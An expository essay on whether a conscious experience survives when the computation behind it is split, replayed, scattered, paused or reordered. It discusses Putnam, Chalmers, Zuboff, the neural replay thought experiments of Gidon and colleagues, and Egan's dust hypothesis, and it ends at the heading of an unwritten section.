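# Does a conscious experience survive when its computation is cut into parts?

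## What it means to cut up a conscious computation

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a conscious experience, such as the pain of a scraped knee, either is a computation or results from one. An engineer can run a computation in pieces on machines far apart, remove the parts it is not using, record it and play the recording back, or look up some of the answers instead of working them out. If the computation behind the pain were changed in one of these ways, the pain might vanish, fade, become two pains, or go on exactly as before. Thought experiments of this kind, informally called "salami-slicing", test what it means to say that a computation is enough for an experience.

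Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge* raises the problem with a fable about a djinn that wants a human enemy to suffer over and over. The djinn believes that a good enough simulation of the man will suffer just as he would, so it simulates him by advancing his quantum state one small step at a time. This is exhausting, so the djinn rewrites the state as a sum of states of definite energy, each of which changes simply and independently of the others. It can now compute the man's state at any moment without computing the moments in between.

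The djinn then wonders whether the man suffers a tenth as much if it computes only a tenth of the timesteps, and whether one timestep would be enough if the man remembers suffering in it. Nearly all the work went into the rewriting, which is only a change of coordinates and should have no physical effect. So perhaps the suffering was already there when the djinn picked the starting state and the equation, before it had computed anything. Aguirre leaves the djinn perplexed. It believed that running the right computation brings about the suffering, but it never had an account of what counts as running one.

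### Terms

"Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be a given creature or system. A *computation* is a set of rules that fixes the next state and the output for each state of a machine and each input. A *trace* is the sequence of states that a computation passes through on one run. A calculator that adds 2 and 2 goes through a short trace, while the rules of addition cover every sum that anyone could have typed in. A physical system *implements* a computation when it really carries that computation out.

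*Computationalism* about consciousness is the view that performing the right computation is enough for having a given experience, whatever the machine is made of. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines, describes a closely related view, computational functionalism, as popular. Gamez points out in *Computation Theories of Consciousness* that a computation linked to consciousness would have to keep that link even if a person worked through it by hand, or if it ran on the cogs of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine.

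You don't have to be a materialist to hold this view. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that consciousness is something over and above the physical, but in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) he argues that any two systems with the same functional organization have the same sort of experience. In his view, laws of nature tie the experience to the organization. The question at the start included both "consists in" and "results from" because cutting up the computation raises the same puzzles either way.

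One thing *supervenes* on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does too. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because the picture cannot change unless at least one pixel does. Most participants in this debate accept that experience supervenes on physical facts of some kind, at least given the actual laws of nature. They disagree about which facts, and especially about whether these include what a machine would have done in circumstances that never arose.

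*Grain* is the level of detail, in parts and in time steps, at which one describes a computation. Campero and colleagues borrow a scheme of three levels from the vision scientist David Marr. The coarsest level covers only which outputs go with which inputs. The next covers the method for getting from input to output, so it distinguishes bubble sort from merge sort, though both put a list in order. The lowest level is the physical machinery. Computationalism could be a claim about the coarsest level or about the method, and the choice makes a big difference to what one may cut. A computationalist who cares only about inputs and outputs will let an engineer replace the whole interior of a machine, but one who cares about the method won't, and then has to say how much detail belongs to the method.

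Integrated information theory (IIT) is a rival view on which experience depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure rather than the program it runs, so two machines with the same function can differ in experience. Its proponents still think experience supervenes on the physical. According to *Consciousness* (2014), experiences can differ only if the underlying mechanism differs, though different physical states can give rise to the same experience.

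### Putnam's rock

The obvious way to check whether a physical system implements a computation is to pair the system's physical states with the computation's formal states, let the system run, and see whether the states occur in the order the rules require. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this test is worthless because a rock passes it for any program. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument step by step before answering it.

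Putnam worked with finite-state automata that take no input. Such a machine has a finite list of states and, for each state, a rule that fixes the next one. His example flips back and forth between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it must go ABABABA. Now take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings act on it all the time, and Putnam assumed that for this reason its total physical state, in perfect detail, never repeats. Let $s_1$ be the range of states that the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the range for the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. Then define two broader states by lumping these together:

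$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6$$

If we pair $a$ with A and $b$ with B, the rock goes through $abababa$, as required. The construction doesn't depend on the rock or on this automaton. If we lump the states differently, the same seven minutes will match any other inputless automaton. So if computationalism is true and some automaton of this kind is enough for a mind, the rock has that mind. Putnam took this as a reason to stop basing the theory of mind on computation.

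Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run. The rock went from $a$ to $b$ on this occasion, but it might have gone into a different state if the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, so the transition is a coincidence and not a regularity. An automaton also usually has rules for states that do not come up on a given run. If its table also has C leading to D, then something about the rock must make it true that the rock would go into D if it were in C, and Putnam's construction does not supply this. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that $a$ and $b$ are arbitrary collections of physical states rather than proper ones, because nobody has an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

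These are *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. A system has *counterfactual sensitivity* when it would have responded correctly to inputs it did not receive. Chalmers proposes that implementation requires this sensitivity, meaning that the system would make the right transition from every state and input in the table, including those that never arise.

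### A stricter condition

Chalmers shows that this requirement is still too easy to satisfy if nothing else changes. A rock could have a clock, meaning a part that steps through a sequence of states whatever the conditions around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever of its many positions it is set to. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the spare dial positions provide states to pair with the parts of the automaton that the run did not visit. If the clock's sequence is long enough, the rock with its clock and dial satisfies every counterfactual in the table of any inputless automaton. Chalmers concludes that inputless automata have too little structure to be a sensible description of a mind.

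Adding inputs helps because the next state must then depend on them, but it still leaves a loophole. If the system records all its inputs, each possible input history puts it in a distinct physical state, which can be paired with whatever formal state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that output zero for every number they receive, one of which first tests whether the number is prime. If the other machine is given a dial and an input record, it implements the prime-tester under this definition. A giant *lookup table* (a stored list of answers, one for each possible input, that replaces working the answer out) would probably qualify for the same reason.

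What these false cases have in common is that the formal states have no parts. Chalmers therefore moves to the *combinatorial-state automaton*, a machine whose state is a list of separate sub-states, $[S^1, \ldots, S^n]$, like the cells of a grid or the registers of a processor. Its rules have the form

$$([I^1,\ldots,I^k],\,[S^1,\ldots,S^n]) \;\rightarrow\; ([S'^1,\ldots,S'^n],\,[O^1,\ldots,O^l])$$

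where the $I$s are the parts of the input, the $O$s the parts of the output, and the primes mark the next state. A physical system implements the automaton if one can divide its internal state into sub-states $[s^1,\ldots,s^n]$, each in its own region of the system, and find a mapping $f$ from physical to formal sub-states (with similar mappings for inputs and outputs) such that, for every rule in the table,

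$$f(s^j)=S^j \text{ and } f(i^m)=I^m \text{ for all } j, m \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the system goes into } [s'^1,\ldots,s'^n] \text{ and emits } [o^1,\ldots,o^l]$$

$$\text{with } f(s'^j)=S'^j \text{ and } f(o^r)=O^r \text{ for all } j, r.$$

The arrow here stands for causation, and it has to hold even for states and inputs that never occur. The system must have as many separate parts as the automaton has, and any combination of settings of those parts, together with any input, must cause the parts to move to the settings that the table prescribes. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, another paper by Chalmers, says more briefly that the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation.

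A rock cannot meet this condition, because its lumped-together states do not divide into parts that one could set independently and that would then affect each other in the prescribed way. Chalmers finds one family of unintended systems that does meet it. A system in which every part records the complete previous state of every other part can satisfy the table. But with three parts, its records triple in length at each step and are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long after 100 steps, so no such system could exist for long. He still thinks a proper definition ought to exclude it, but leaves open how.

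Gamez holds that no theory of implementation works, including the repaired one, and that being a computer is just a use that people make of an object. People can use an orrery to find the date of the next planetary alignment, but they can also find it by watching the planets themselves, which behave the same whether or not anyone uses them this way. Campero and colleagues describe a similar freedom in how to interpret a single electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if we read 5 volts as 1, and OR if we read it as 0.

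Chalmers can accept much of this. An object can implement many computations at once, and an observer can choose which to discuss, but whether the object meets the condition for any given computation is still an objective matter. Relabeling the voltages does not change which combinations of inputs cause which outputs. But if Gamez is right, there is no fact about which computation a brain performs, so there is no definite computation to cut up. The thought experiments make sense only if some condition like Chalmers's is at least roughly correct.

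### One gate replaced

A circuit with three inputs is enough to show where the condition bites. Let

$$y = (a \text{ AND } b) \text{ XOR } c$$

The AND gate outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The wire between them carries a signal $g$. On the input $(a,b,c) = (1,0,1)$, the signal is $g=0$ and the output is $y=1$. We now remove the AND gate and connect the wire to a fixed 0.

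| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $g$, intact | $y$, intact | $y$, with $g$ fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

The trace on $(1,0,1)$ is unchanged, with $g$ still 0 and $y$ still 1. But the circuit now gives the wrong output on 2 of the 8 possible inputs, so by Chalmers's condition it no longer implements the original computation. It computes the simpler function $y=c$.

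Nobody thinks that two gates feel anything. But suppose a circuit the size of a brain is in pain, and an engineer makes one substitution of this sort at a point where it doesn't affect what happens next. Could the substitution change the pain?

Campero and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Colin Klein, among others, the worry that computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Klein points to anesthesia, which presumably works by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002), a reply to Chalmers, concludes that what could have happened makes no difference to consciousness.

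The anesthesia example is weaker than it looks. An anesthetic changes both what neurons do and what they would have done in other circumstances, so the example can't show which change made the patient unconscious. An experiment that separated the two would have to disable only neurons that were silent at the time. But that would leave the trace unchanged, so everything the subject says or does on that run would also be unchanged, including any report of how it felt. This is a large part of why the dispute relies on thought experiments.

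Chalmers, on the other hand, thinks the unused possibilities are what make something a mind. A wind-up toy or a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could only work in one way. He considers people who are blind, deaf and paralyzed, who plainly have minds despite having almost no input or output. He says they keep the potential to respond, because if their visual cortex were stimulated, the rest of the brain would react in rich and particular ways. This is persuasive about cognition, which is largely the ability to cope with varied circumstances, but less so about how things feel during a given second. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that the philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised this doubt and that it needs separate treatment.

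IIT offers a different reason for thinking that idle parts matter. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from its literature of three networks, each with three on-off units, that all count to eight. All three begin by going from 000 to 100 to 010, but they are wired differently. In state 100, the theory assigns a rich structure of experience to one network and a poorer one to another. The third does not count as a single experiencing thing, because it breaks up into two smaller ones. So IIT, which has a serious following, lets experience vary while the trace stays the same. It does this by rejecting computationalism, and it still needs an explanation of how an unexercised power contributes to a feeling. Campero and colleagues cite Fekete and Edelman for the point that any view on which experience depends on potential needs such an explanation.

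Computationalism as defined above makes the right computation sufficient for the experience but not necessary, so a computationalist could avoid the dispute by saying that the altered circuit still has the pain because of the simpler computation it still performs. But it is unclear how far such substitutions can go. On any single run, a constant could supply the output of any gate. If a fixed 1 also replaces the XOR gate, the trace on $(1,0,1)$ stays the same, but the output is now the same for all 8 inputs and wrong for 4 of them. In a machine that runs for many steps, replacing gates this way requires a timed list of constants, which is a recording. Someone who says the pain survives every substitution ends up attributing it to something not much better organized than Putnam's rock. The alternative is to say that the pain disappears at some point, or fades, because of changes that had no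 effect on anything that happened.

### Two senses of "counterfactual computation"

The phrase "counterfactual computation" has two unrelated uses. In the discussion so far, it would mean the unused branches of an ordinary computation, which are the rows of the table that the actual input didn't select. The machine ran, and the question is whether what it would have done on other inputs contributes to what it felt on this one.

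Physicists use "counterfactual computation" to mean a quantum technique for learning a computer's output from a set-up in which, on the standard description, the computer did not run. FQXi's *Schrödinger's Zombie* (2019), a report from a physics meeting in Tuscany, describes how Adam Brown of Stanford University applied the idea to a simulated brain, so that one could find out what the brain would be thinking even though it is not thinking it. Here the whole run is missing, not just the side branches. Below, "quantum counterfactual computation" means the physicists' technique, and "counterfactual sensitivity" means the ordinary capacity to respond to other inputs.

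### What each case cuts

Six cases follow, and they do not all cut the same thing.

- Scattering a brain across space and time cuts the contact between its parts. Each part still goes through the activity it would have gone through inside the skull.
- Stripping a machine of the parts it does not use cuts its counterfactual sensitivity and leaves the trace alone, as with the AND gate. Maudlin's imaginary machine Olympia is the best-known example.
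- Overriding neurons with a recording of themselves cuts the causal links from each state to the next. What remains is a *replay*, a process that reproduces a trace without each state producing its successor in the original way. Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, about experience during a gradual replacement of neurons, bears on this case.
- Skipping steps, looking up their results or rearranging them cuts the intermediate work, or its order, and keeps the answers.
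- Quantum counterfactual computation cuts the run itself and still delivers the output.
- Splitting a computer lengthwise cuts only its material. In *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (2022), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a computer with water-based logic gates that a switch can slice in half, gate by gate and channel by channel. Each half then performs the entire computation, with no change in the total amount of matter, and the puzzle is how many experiences there are.

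## A brain scattered across space and time

The classic case of scattering comes from *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a short story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. A rich young man's body is rotting away, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends move his brain into a nutrient bath and use electrodes to make its neurons fire as they would in pleasant situations. The friends all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which says that nervous system activity determines whether someone has an experience and what it is like. They disagree about whether the activity causes the experience or is the experience, but set this aside because it doesn't affect their plans.

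Normally you see the bottom of a frozen pond by standing on the ice and looking through a hole. In the bath, there is no pond or body. The friends produce only the neural firing, and they believe that the man sees the pond. They reason that the pond mattered only as a way of getting the neurons to fire, so the experience doesn't need a pond if something else can produce the same firing. Dreams make this easy to accept, and the friends then apply the same reasoning to everything else.

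### From one bath to billions

One night a drunk watchman stumbles into the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. Rather than wait two months for it to heal, a scientist named Bert proposes to run tiny wires from each severed neuron to its old partner on the other side. His colleague Cassander objects that the hemispheres' *proximity* may be essential to a whole-brain experience, and not just the usual means of producing one. The others ask how the wiring could matter to their friend when nothing in the structures behind his speech, thought or awareness would encode it. They add that if they connected a mouth to the brain, he would tell them he was having fun.

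The wires fail because signals would take slightly longer to cross than in an intact brain, so the two halves would fall out of step. Radio has the same defect. Bert then thinks of a device that uses a prepared program to feed each hemisphere the impulses the other would have sent. Nothing has to cross the gap, so there is no delay, and the two halves can sit in laboratories on opposite sides of town. This gives up *causal connection*, since neither hemisphere now affects the other. Cassander is more worried than before, but he gets the same answer. A programmed impulse would affect the neurons just as a transmitted one would, and the mouth would say the same things.

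The friends next give up *synchronization*. Each hemisphere gets everything it needs from its own program, so one laboratory can run its half of the pattern today and the other tomorrow. The friends also give up *topology*, the spatial arrangement of the parts. At this stage, that just means the hemispheres no longer have to face each other.

Ten centuries later the project is still going. So many people want to take part that each neuron now has its own bath and attendant. The billions of attendants belong to a civilization that fills the galaxy. They laugh at anyone who worries about proximity or topology, but they take it for granted that the neurons must fire in the original order and timing. Later Cassanders had urged people to keep the original timing, and the condition came back without anyone asking whether it was essential. Zuboff suggests that it returned because ignoring the timing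 of single neurons would have made the art of programming absurd.

An attendant called Spoilar takes the last steps. When his neuron wears out, he replaces it with another of the same type, which gives up *neural identity*, the requirement that the cells be the same ones. This seems harmless, because metabolism replaces the matter in every cell anyway. Then someone falls against a neighbor's bath and breaks it shortly before the neighbor's neuron is due to fire, and the neighbor asks to use Spoilar's. Spoilar realizes that he needn't move it, since position doesn't matter. But if one neuron can stand in for another of its type, it can stand in for all of them by firing repeatedly. Nothing in the neuron would register that it was repeating itself, or when it fired relative to the rest. So a single firing of one neuron of each type would be enough for every experience that any brain could have,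 and ordinary heads already supply those firings.

A second thinker, also named Spoilar, reaches the same conclusion by considering the attendants who stand next to the baths. In each attendant's head, perhaps millions of neurons of each type are firing at any given moment, so whatever the baths contribute to an experience is already happening in the attendants' heads.

Zuboff's two Spoilars then apply this to themselves. If a scattered cloud of firings is enough for any experience, either of them might be such a cloud, and neither has any reason to believe that he has a body or a past. Yet people believe in neurons only because of experiences they had in laboratories, so anyone who accepts the whole argument loses the evidence for the neural theory it began with. The Spoilars conclude that physiology undermines itself unless at least some of Cassander's conditions hold.

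This result is weaker than a contradiction, because experiences might really arise this easily even if nobody could ever have good reason to think so. Cosmologists face a similar problem with "Boltzmann brains", brains that random fluctuations would assemble, complete with false memories, if the universe lasted long enough. A theory that implies most observers are Boltzmann brains undermines our reason to trust the observations that supported it. It seems sensible to treat such a result as a sign of a mistake somewhere, but the story doesn't show which condition the friends should have kept.

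### Where the chain can stop

The story relies mainly on the question "How would the neuron know?", which is a bad argument. Even in an intact skull, a neuron would fire in the same way if every other neuron disappeared and an electrode supplied its input. If a fact could matter only by affecting individual neurons, it wouldn't matter whether the other neurons fired, and the overall pattern would have no role. But the neural theory was about the pattern, which is a matter of how the parts are related, so we can't tell whether a relation matters by checking whether it affects the individual parts.

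The appeal to what the mouth says is no better. In the wired brain, its words are some evidence because the state of both hemispheres causes them. Once programs supply the impulses, the programs determine the words, as they would if they drove a loudspeaker, so the words lose that value as evidence.

That removes a reason for dropping the conditions, but we still don't know which to keep. Proximity is hard to defend by itself, because neurons in a normal brain already have gaps between them and there is no obvious distance at which an experience should stop. Proximity would matter if experience were the brain's electromagnetic field, as some theories hold, because moving the parts changes the field. Cassander also mentions an "experiential field". But these theories are not computationalist, since two machines could carry out the same computation and have very different fields.

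Neural identity is even less plausible, but Spoilar moved too quickly from replacing a neuron to sharing one. A replacement takes over one role, whereas his shared neuron plays many roles at once. A computer can share one processor among a million simulated neurons by updating them in turn, but it needs a separate memory entry for each neuron's state. Spoilar's single neuron has no such record. So we can allow both replacement and sharing without reducing the brain to one firing of each type.

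The attendants settled on keeping order and timing without causal connection, which might look like a reasonable compromise. Special relativity causes trouble for it. If two events are so far apart that light couldn't have traveled from one to the other, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which came first. Their disagreement about the timing is roughly

$$\Delta t = \frac{v\,x}{c^2}$$

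where $x$ is the distance between the events, $v$ the relative speed of the observers and $c$ the speed of light. For neurons at opposite ends of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, someone strolling at one meter per second and someone standing still will disagree by about three hours. So there is no observer-independent fact about whether these neurons fired in the right order, let alone to the nearest millisecond. It would be odd if the young man's pleasure depended on who was out for a walk. Events that cause one another don't have this problem, because the cause comes before the effect for every observer.

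Chalmers's condition for implementation gives a computationalist another reason to stop at causal connection, because the arrow in it stands for causation. If the wires were fast enough, the wired brain would meet the condition. The programmed brain doesn't, because changing what one hemisphere did wouldn't affect the other. Neurons within each hemisphere still respond to each other as usual, so each hemisphere carries out its own half of the computation, with a program feeding it inputs, but no computation involves both. Requiring causal connection also rules out the second Spoilar's discovery, because the neurons in the attendants' heads don't make each other fire in the young man's pattern. One can pick out firings that match the pattern, but this is what Putnam did when he grouped together the states of a rock.

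Causal connection also helps to explain why an experience includes some neurons and not others. In the story, a neuron in the middle of a chain takes part in the chain's activity and, at the same moment, in a programmed experience somewhere else. Every neuron belongs to countless experiences in this way unless causation matters, in which case neurons belong to the same experience when they affect each other.

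But stopping here creates two problems. The experience now depends on where an impulse came from, even though this makes no difference to any neuron's firing or to anything the man says. It is also unclear what would have happened if Bert had used programs for only some of the many fibers that the wires replaced. The whole-brain experience might have ended at some number of programmed fibers, or it might have weakened gradually.

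We also need to know which causal connections count. Suppose each program is a recording of what the other hemisphere did last week. Then one hemisphere's past firing has caused the other's firing, by way of a tape, but what the first hemisphere does now has no effect on the second. To exclude the tape, a defender of causal connection has to require that the second hemisphere be able to respond if the first does something else. This requirement is a form of counterfactual sensitivity, which many people find a less plausible ingredient of experience than causation.

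### Record, replay, disconnect, scatter

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum turn the story into a sequence of laboratory procedures. Their working hypothesis is that neurons' firing causes consciousness. A participant looks at a green light and presses a button when she sees it, while experimenters record every action potential, the electrical spike with which a neuron signals, from every neuron in her brain. Recording every neuron is far beyond current technology. The largest electrode array they mention has 65,536 channels, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. But laboratories routinely record and trigger spikes in single neurons.

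The first step is to replay the recording into the same brain. A voltage clamp, an electrode with an amplifier, holds each neuron at its recorded voltage and overrides any signals from its neighbors. All the neurons fire exactly as before, including those that control her finger, so she presses the button. But the neurons no longer cause each other to fire, because the clamps control them all. If you think she no longer sees green, you have to explain what besides the firing made the difference.

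Next, the experimenters disconnect the neurons. They have replaced the receptors at her synapses with versions that light can block, and they now illuminate the brain. They leave the connections to the spinal cord open so that her finger still moves. The firing doesn't change, because the clamps were already controlling it. Finally, while the replay continues, a surgeon cuts out her visual cortex, at first leaving it in place and then moving it away. Repeating this with smaller and smaller pieces would leave single neurons scattered around the world.

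Gidon and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts that the experience survives the replay will have trouble objecting to the later steps, since these change neither the firing nor its causes. They add that the same argument would apply if one also recorded and replayed other processes, such as calcium levels or neurotransmitter release. They then ask where the experience would end under several theories of consciousness.

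| Theory | Where the experience ends, according to Gidon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | At the replay, because the clamps override all interaction between neurons |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Possibly at the removal of the visual cortex, because this changes the field |
| Global workspace theory (consciousness as brain-wide broadcasting of information) | Nothing in the theory requires it to end |
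| Recurrent processing theory (consciousness as feedback between areas of the cortex) | Nothing in the theory requires it to end, if feedback serves only to make neurons fire |
| Dendritic integration theory (their own) | The theory doesn't settle the matter |
| John Searle's biological naturalism | Unclear, because Searle doesn't specify which causal powers matter |

The entry for global workspace theory is open to dispute. Broadcasting information means sending it to parts of the brain that then use it. In the replay, every part fires as if it had received a broadcast, but nothing it receives affects its firing. A workspace theorist could reasonably say that the replay is only a recording of a broadcast.

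Gidon and colleagues compare the brain with other organs to argue against the view that cause and effect between neurons is essential to experience. If you recorded the activity of every muscle cell in a heart and replayed it, the heart would still pump blood. A stomach under replay would still digest food. They ask why the brain should be the one organ where replay fails. One answer is that pumping is an effect on the blood, and anything that makes the muscle contract in the right way will produce it. But if you play recordings of both sides of a phone call in two empty rooms, you get the original sounds without anyone answering anyone. The comparison with the heart works only if experience is more like pumping than like a conversation, and computationalists have reason to deny that.

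Gidon and colleagues also call the replay a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out whether consciousness depends on activity or on cause and effect. This seems too hopeful. They point to implants in the visual cortex, which already let some blind people see. If cause and effect matter, they say, then stimulating a larger area with more electrodes could at some point diminish vision instead of improving it. But as in the anesthesia example, if the implant reproduced the natural firing exactly, the patient would give the same reports as in normal vision, whichever hypothesis was true.

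On *BI 138 Matthew Larkum*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, Larkum credits Gidon with the idea and retells it with a film instead of a green light. He thinks he would say no at the first step, but he calls himself "very conflicted" and says he doesn't know the answer.

### Who still thought it was conscious

*How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, gives poll results for a similar sequence of steps. You wave at yourself in a mirror for 30 seconds, and the question at each step is whether you would still see yourself waving. 70% thought so during the replay, 28% once the synapses were blocked, and 24% once the neurons were in laboratories around the world. In a last step that Gidon and colleagues don't have, a mix-up over time zones makes the neurons fire in the wrong order, and 11% still said yes.

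The figures come from a Twitter poll by Anna Schapiro on her own version of the thought experiment. She is probably the associate professor of psychology at the University of Pennsylvania described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's profile *Anna Schapiro*. The respondents were Twitter users who saw the poll and chose to answer, and the blogger doesn't report their number or occupations. So we can't infer from the percentages what neuroscientists or the public think.

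They are still suggestive. Support fell by 42 points when the synapses were blocked, and by only 4 when the neurons were scattered. Yet in the published version, the clamps have already overridden the synapses before the synapses are blocked, so a person who cares about causation should have said no at the replay. Some respondents may have imagined that the replay added spikes to an otherwise normal brain. One of the blog's readers understood it that way and predicted chaos.

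The blogger also doubts that the experience survives once the synapses are blocked, but his reason is memory. The brain stores memories by changing the strength of its synapses, so with them blocked you couldn't remember the episode afterward, and it would seem to you that you had blacked out. He asks in what sense something that can't change you is an experience. But people do have experiences that leave no memory, for instance in the last second before a fatal accident. His argument better supports the conclusion that we could never find out whether there was an experience than the conclusion that there was none.

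### Slowing down and pausing

Zuboff's scientists gave up causal connection because living tissue wouldn't wait for a delayed signal, but a computer can. Suppose two computers on opposite sides of the Earth each simulate one hemisphere in steps of a millisecond, and exchange signals after every step. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometers, so each simulated second takes at least 67 seconds. But every signal arrives at the right step, and each hemisphere still affects the other. If the computers were at opposite ends of the galaxy, one simulated second would take about 100 million years. So a computation can be spread over any distance and keep all its causal connections, though it runs more slowly.

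For a computationalist, slowing the simulation down shouldn't matter, because the rules of a computation usually don't specify how long a change of state takes. The simulated man's pulse, his train of thought and anything else he could use to time himself would slow by the same factor, so he wouldn't notice. We can infer from this what he would believe, which is not quite the same as what he would feel. But unlike in the programmed brain, his beliefs here come about in the normal way.

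Unlike a slowed machine, a paused one stores its state and does nothing between two steps. Digital computers pause constantly. They are idle for part of every clock tick, and their operating systems suspend programs many times a second so that others can use the processor. If gaps destroyed experiences, no ordinary computer could have any, and a computationalist who wanted to allow short gaps but not long ones would have to find a non-arbitrary limit. The more natural view is that a one-second pain with a hundred-year pause in the middle is still a one-second pain, and nobody suffers during the pause.

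For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients wake up afterward with their memories. But they are already unconscious when the activity stops, so these cases are evidence only about pauses between experiences. Nobody has stopped a brain's activity during an experience and then restarted it.

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes a related point about chatbots in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). Users have the impression of talking to one lasting partner, but different data centers may handle successive turns of the same conversation. The text so far links the turns. Because that text helps cause the next reply, the chatbot case is closer to a paused computation than to Zuboff's programmed hemispheres.

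### Running the steps out of order

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham experiments on a software copy of himself. The Copy counts to ten while Durham changes how the computers do the work. Some trials use larger time steps. In others, Durham divides the run into segments and computes them in reverse or jumbled order, on machines scattered around the world. The counting always feels continuous to the Copy.

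Durham takes this to show that the pattern that makes up a person can assemble itself from events scattered over space and time. He then questions whether the pattern needs a computer. He thinks of the universe's events as dust, and argues that for any possible mind or world, some selection of them matches it. On this "dust hypothesis", every such pattern exists from its own point of view, even if its events are out of order and don't cause one another. Durham later starts a simulated world and shuts it down, convinced that its inhabitants will continue in the dust.

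Zuboff's story reaches the same conclusion, but Zuboff treats it as a disaster, while Durham chooses to live in a world based on it. The logician Bruno Marchal has argued for something similar, starting from computationalism.

The trials don't support nearly so much. To run the seventh second before the third, Durham needs the state at the start of the seventh, which he would usually get by computing the first six seconds in order. But then the Copy may already have had the whole experience, and the jumbled run only repeats the computation. We can't learn from the Copy's reports whether the repeat felt like anything, because the Copy would make the same reports either way. Guessing the state instead is hopeless, since a machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. If the rules also work backward, Durham could start from the end, but then later states would cause earlier ones,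 and it isn't obvious that the machine would still be carrying out the same computation. Aguirre's djinn avoided the problem another way, but had to do nearly all of the work beforehand.

It also matters how finely Durham cuts. Ten seconds in one-millisecond steps contain 10,000 states and 9,999 transitions. If he jumbles ten one-second segments, only 9 of those transitions are missing from the new run, and at each of them the machine loads a state that the right predecessor produced in the earlier run. That isn't very different from pausing nine times. If he jumbles all 10,000 states individually, no state in the new run produces its successor, and the run is only a replay in the wrong order. A computationalist can accept that the Copy survives the coarse jumble without accepting that it survives the fine one. The dust hypothesis requires accepting even more than survival of the fine jumble,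 because nothing ever produced the dust's states in order.

Egan has written that he doesn't take the dust hypothesis very seriously, though he hasn't heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. His objection is that the world is too orderly. If every pattern in the dust existed from the inside, far more observers would find themselves in chaos than in a universe with simple, uniform laws. "Far more" is hard to define when there are infinitely many patterns. Still, his objection rests on something we can observe, whereas Zuboff's rests on what we could have reason to believe.

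The order in which we experience things can differ from the order in which the brain handles them. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, in *Time and the Observer* (1992), discuss an illusion in which a red spot flashes, followed by a green spot a short distance away. People see one moving spot that turns green partway across, before the green flash has happened. The brain can't have registered the green before it flashed, so it must have settled the order of events afterward. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the brain doesn't have to represent earlier events first. This helps Durham a little, because it means that experienced time doesn't simply follow the timing of brain events. But the brain still arrives at its version of events by ordinary processing, in which each step causes the next.

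### How long a moment has to be

Aguirre's djinn wondered whether a single timestep of suffering would be enough. That depends partly on whether an experience can be instantaneous. When you hear a melody, you seem to hear one note follow another, not just a single note along with a memory of the last. William James used the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time we seem to take in at once. Estimates of its length range from a fraction of a second to several seconds.

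Philosophers have three main explanations of how we experience change. On the *cinematic* view, experience is a series of still snapshots, and the impression of change comes from their succession. *Retentionalists* agree that each experience is momentary, but think it represents a stretch of time, so that when we hear a melody, the note just past is still present in some form. *Extensionalists*, such as Barry Dainton, think the experience itself lasts as long as the change we experience, and has earlier and later parts.

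If extensionalism is right, a single timestep can't contain the experience of hearing two notes, because that experience has parts that happen at different times. Pausing the computation between the notes would then put a gap inside one experience, and extensionalists would need to say whether its parts can still belong together if the gap lasts a hundred years. If the parts belong together because one leads to the other in the right way, the length of the gap wouldn't matter. If the experience instead has to fill a continuous stretch of physical time, any pause would break it, including the idle part of every tick of a computer's clock.

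The cinematic and retentional views are easier to reconcile with the djinn, but they don't show that one stored state is enough for an experience. An experience can represent an instant, or seem to happen in one, and still take time to produce. In *Time Slices* (2016), Michael Herzog and colleagues argue that the brain processes what we see unconsciously for up to about 400 milliseconds, then produces a single conscious percept. That percept includes information about duration and motion, much as it does about color.

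Computationalism also limits how short an experience can be. A single state isn't a computation, and the same string of bits could be a step in thousands of different programs. If experience requires a computation, the shortest experience needs at least one transition between states, and probably a great many. To a computationalist, it matters that each state causes the next, but not how long the transitions take.

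## A machine stripped of the parts it does not use

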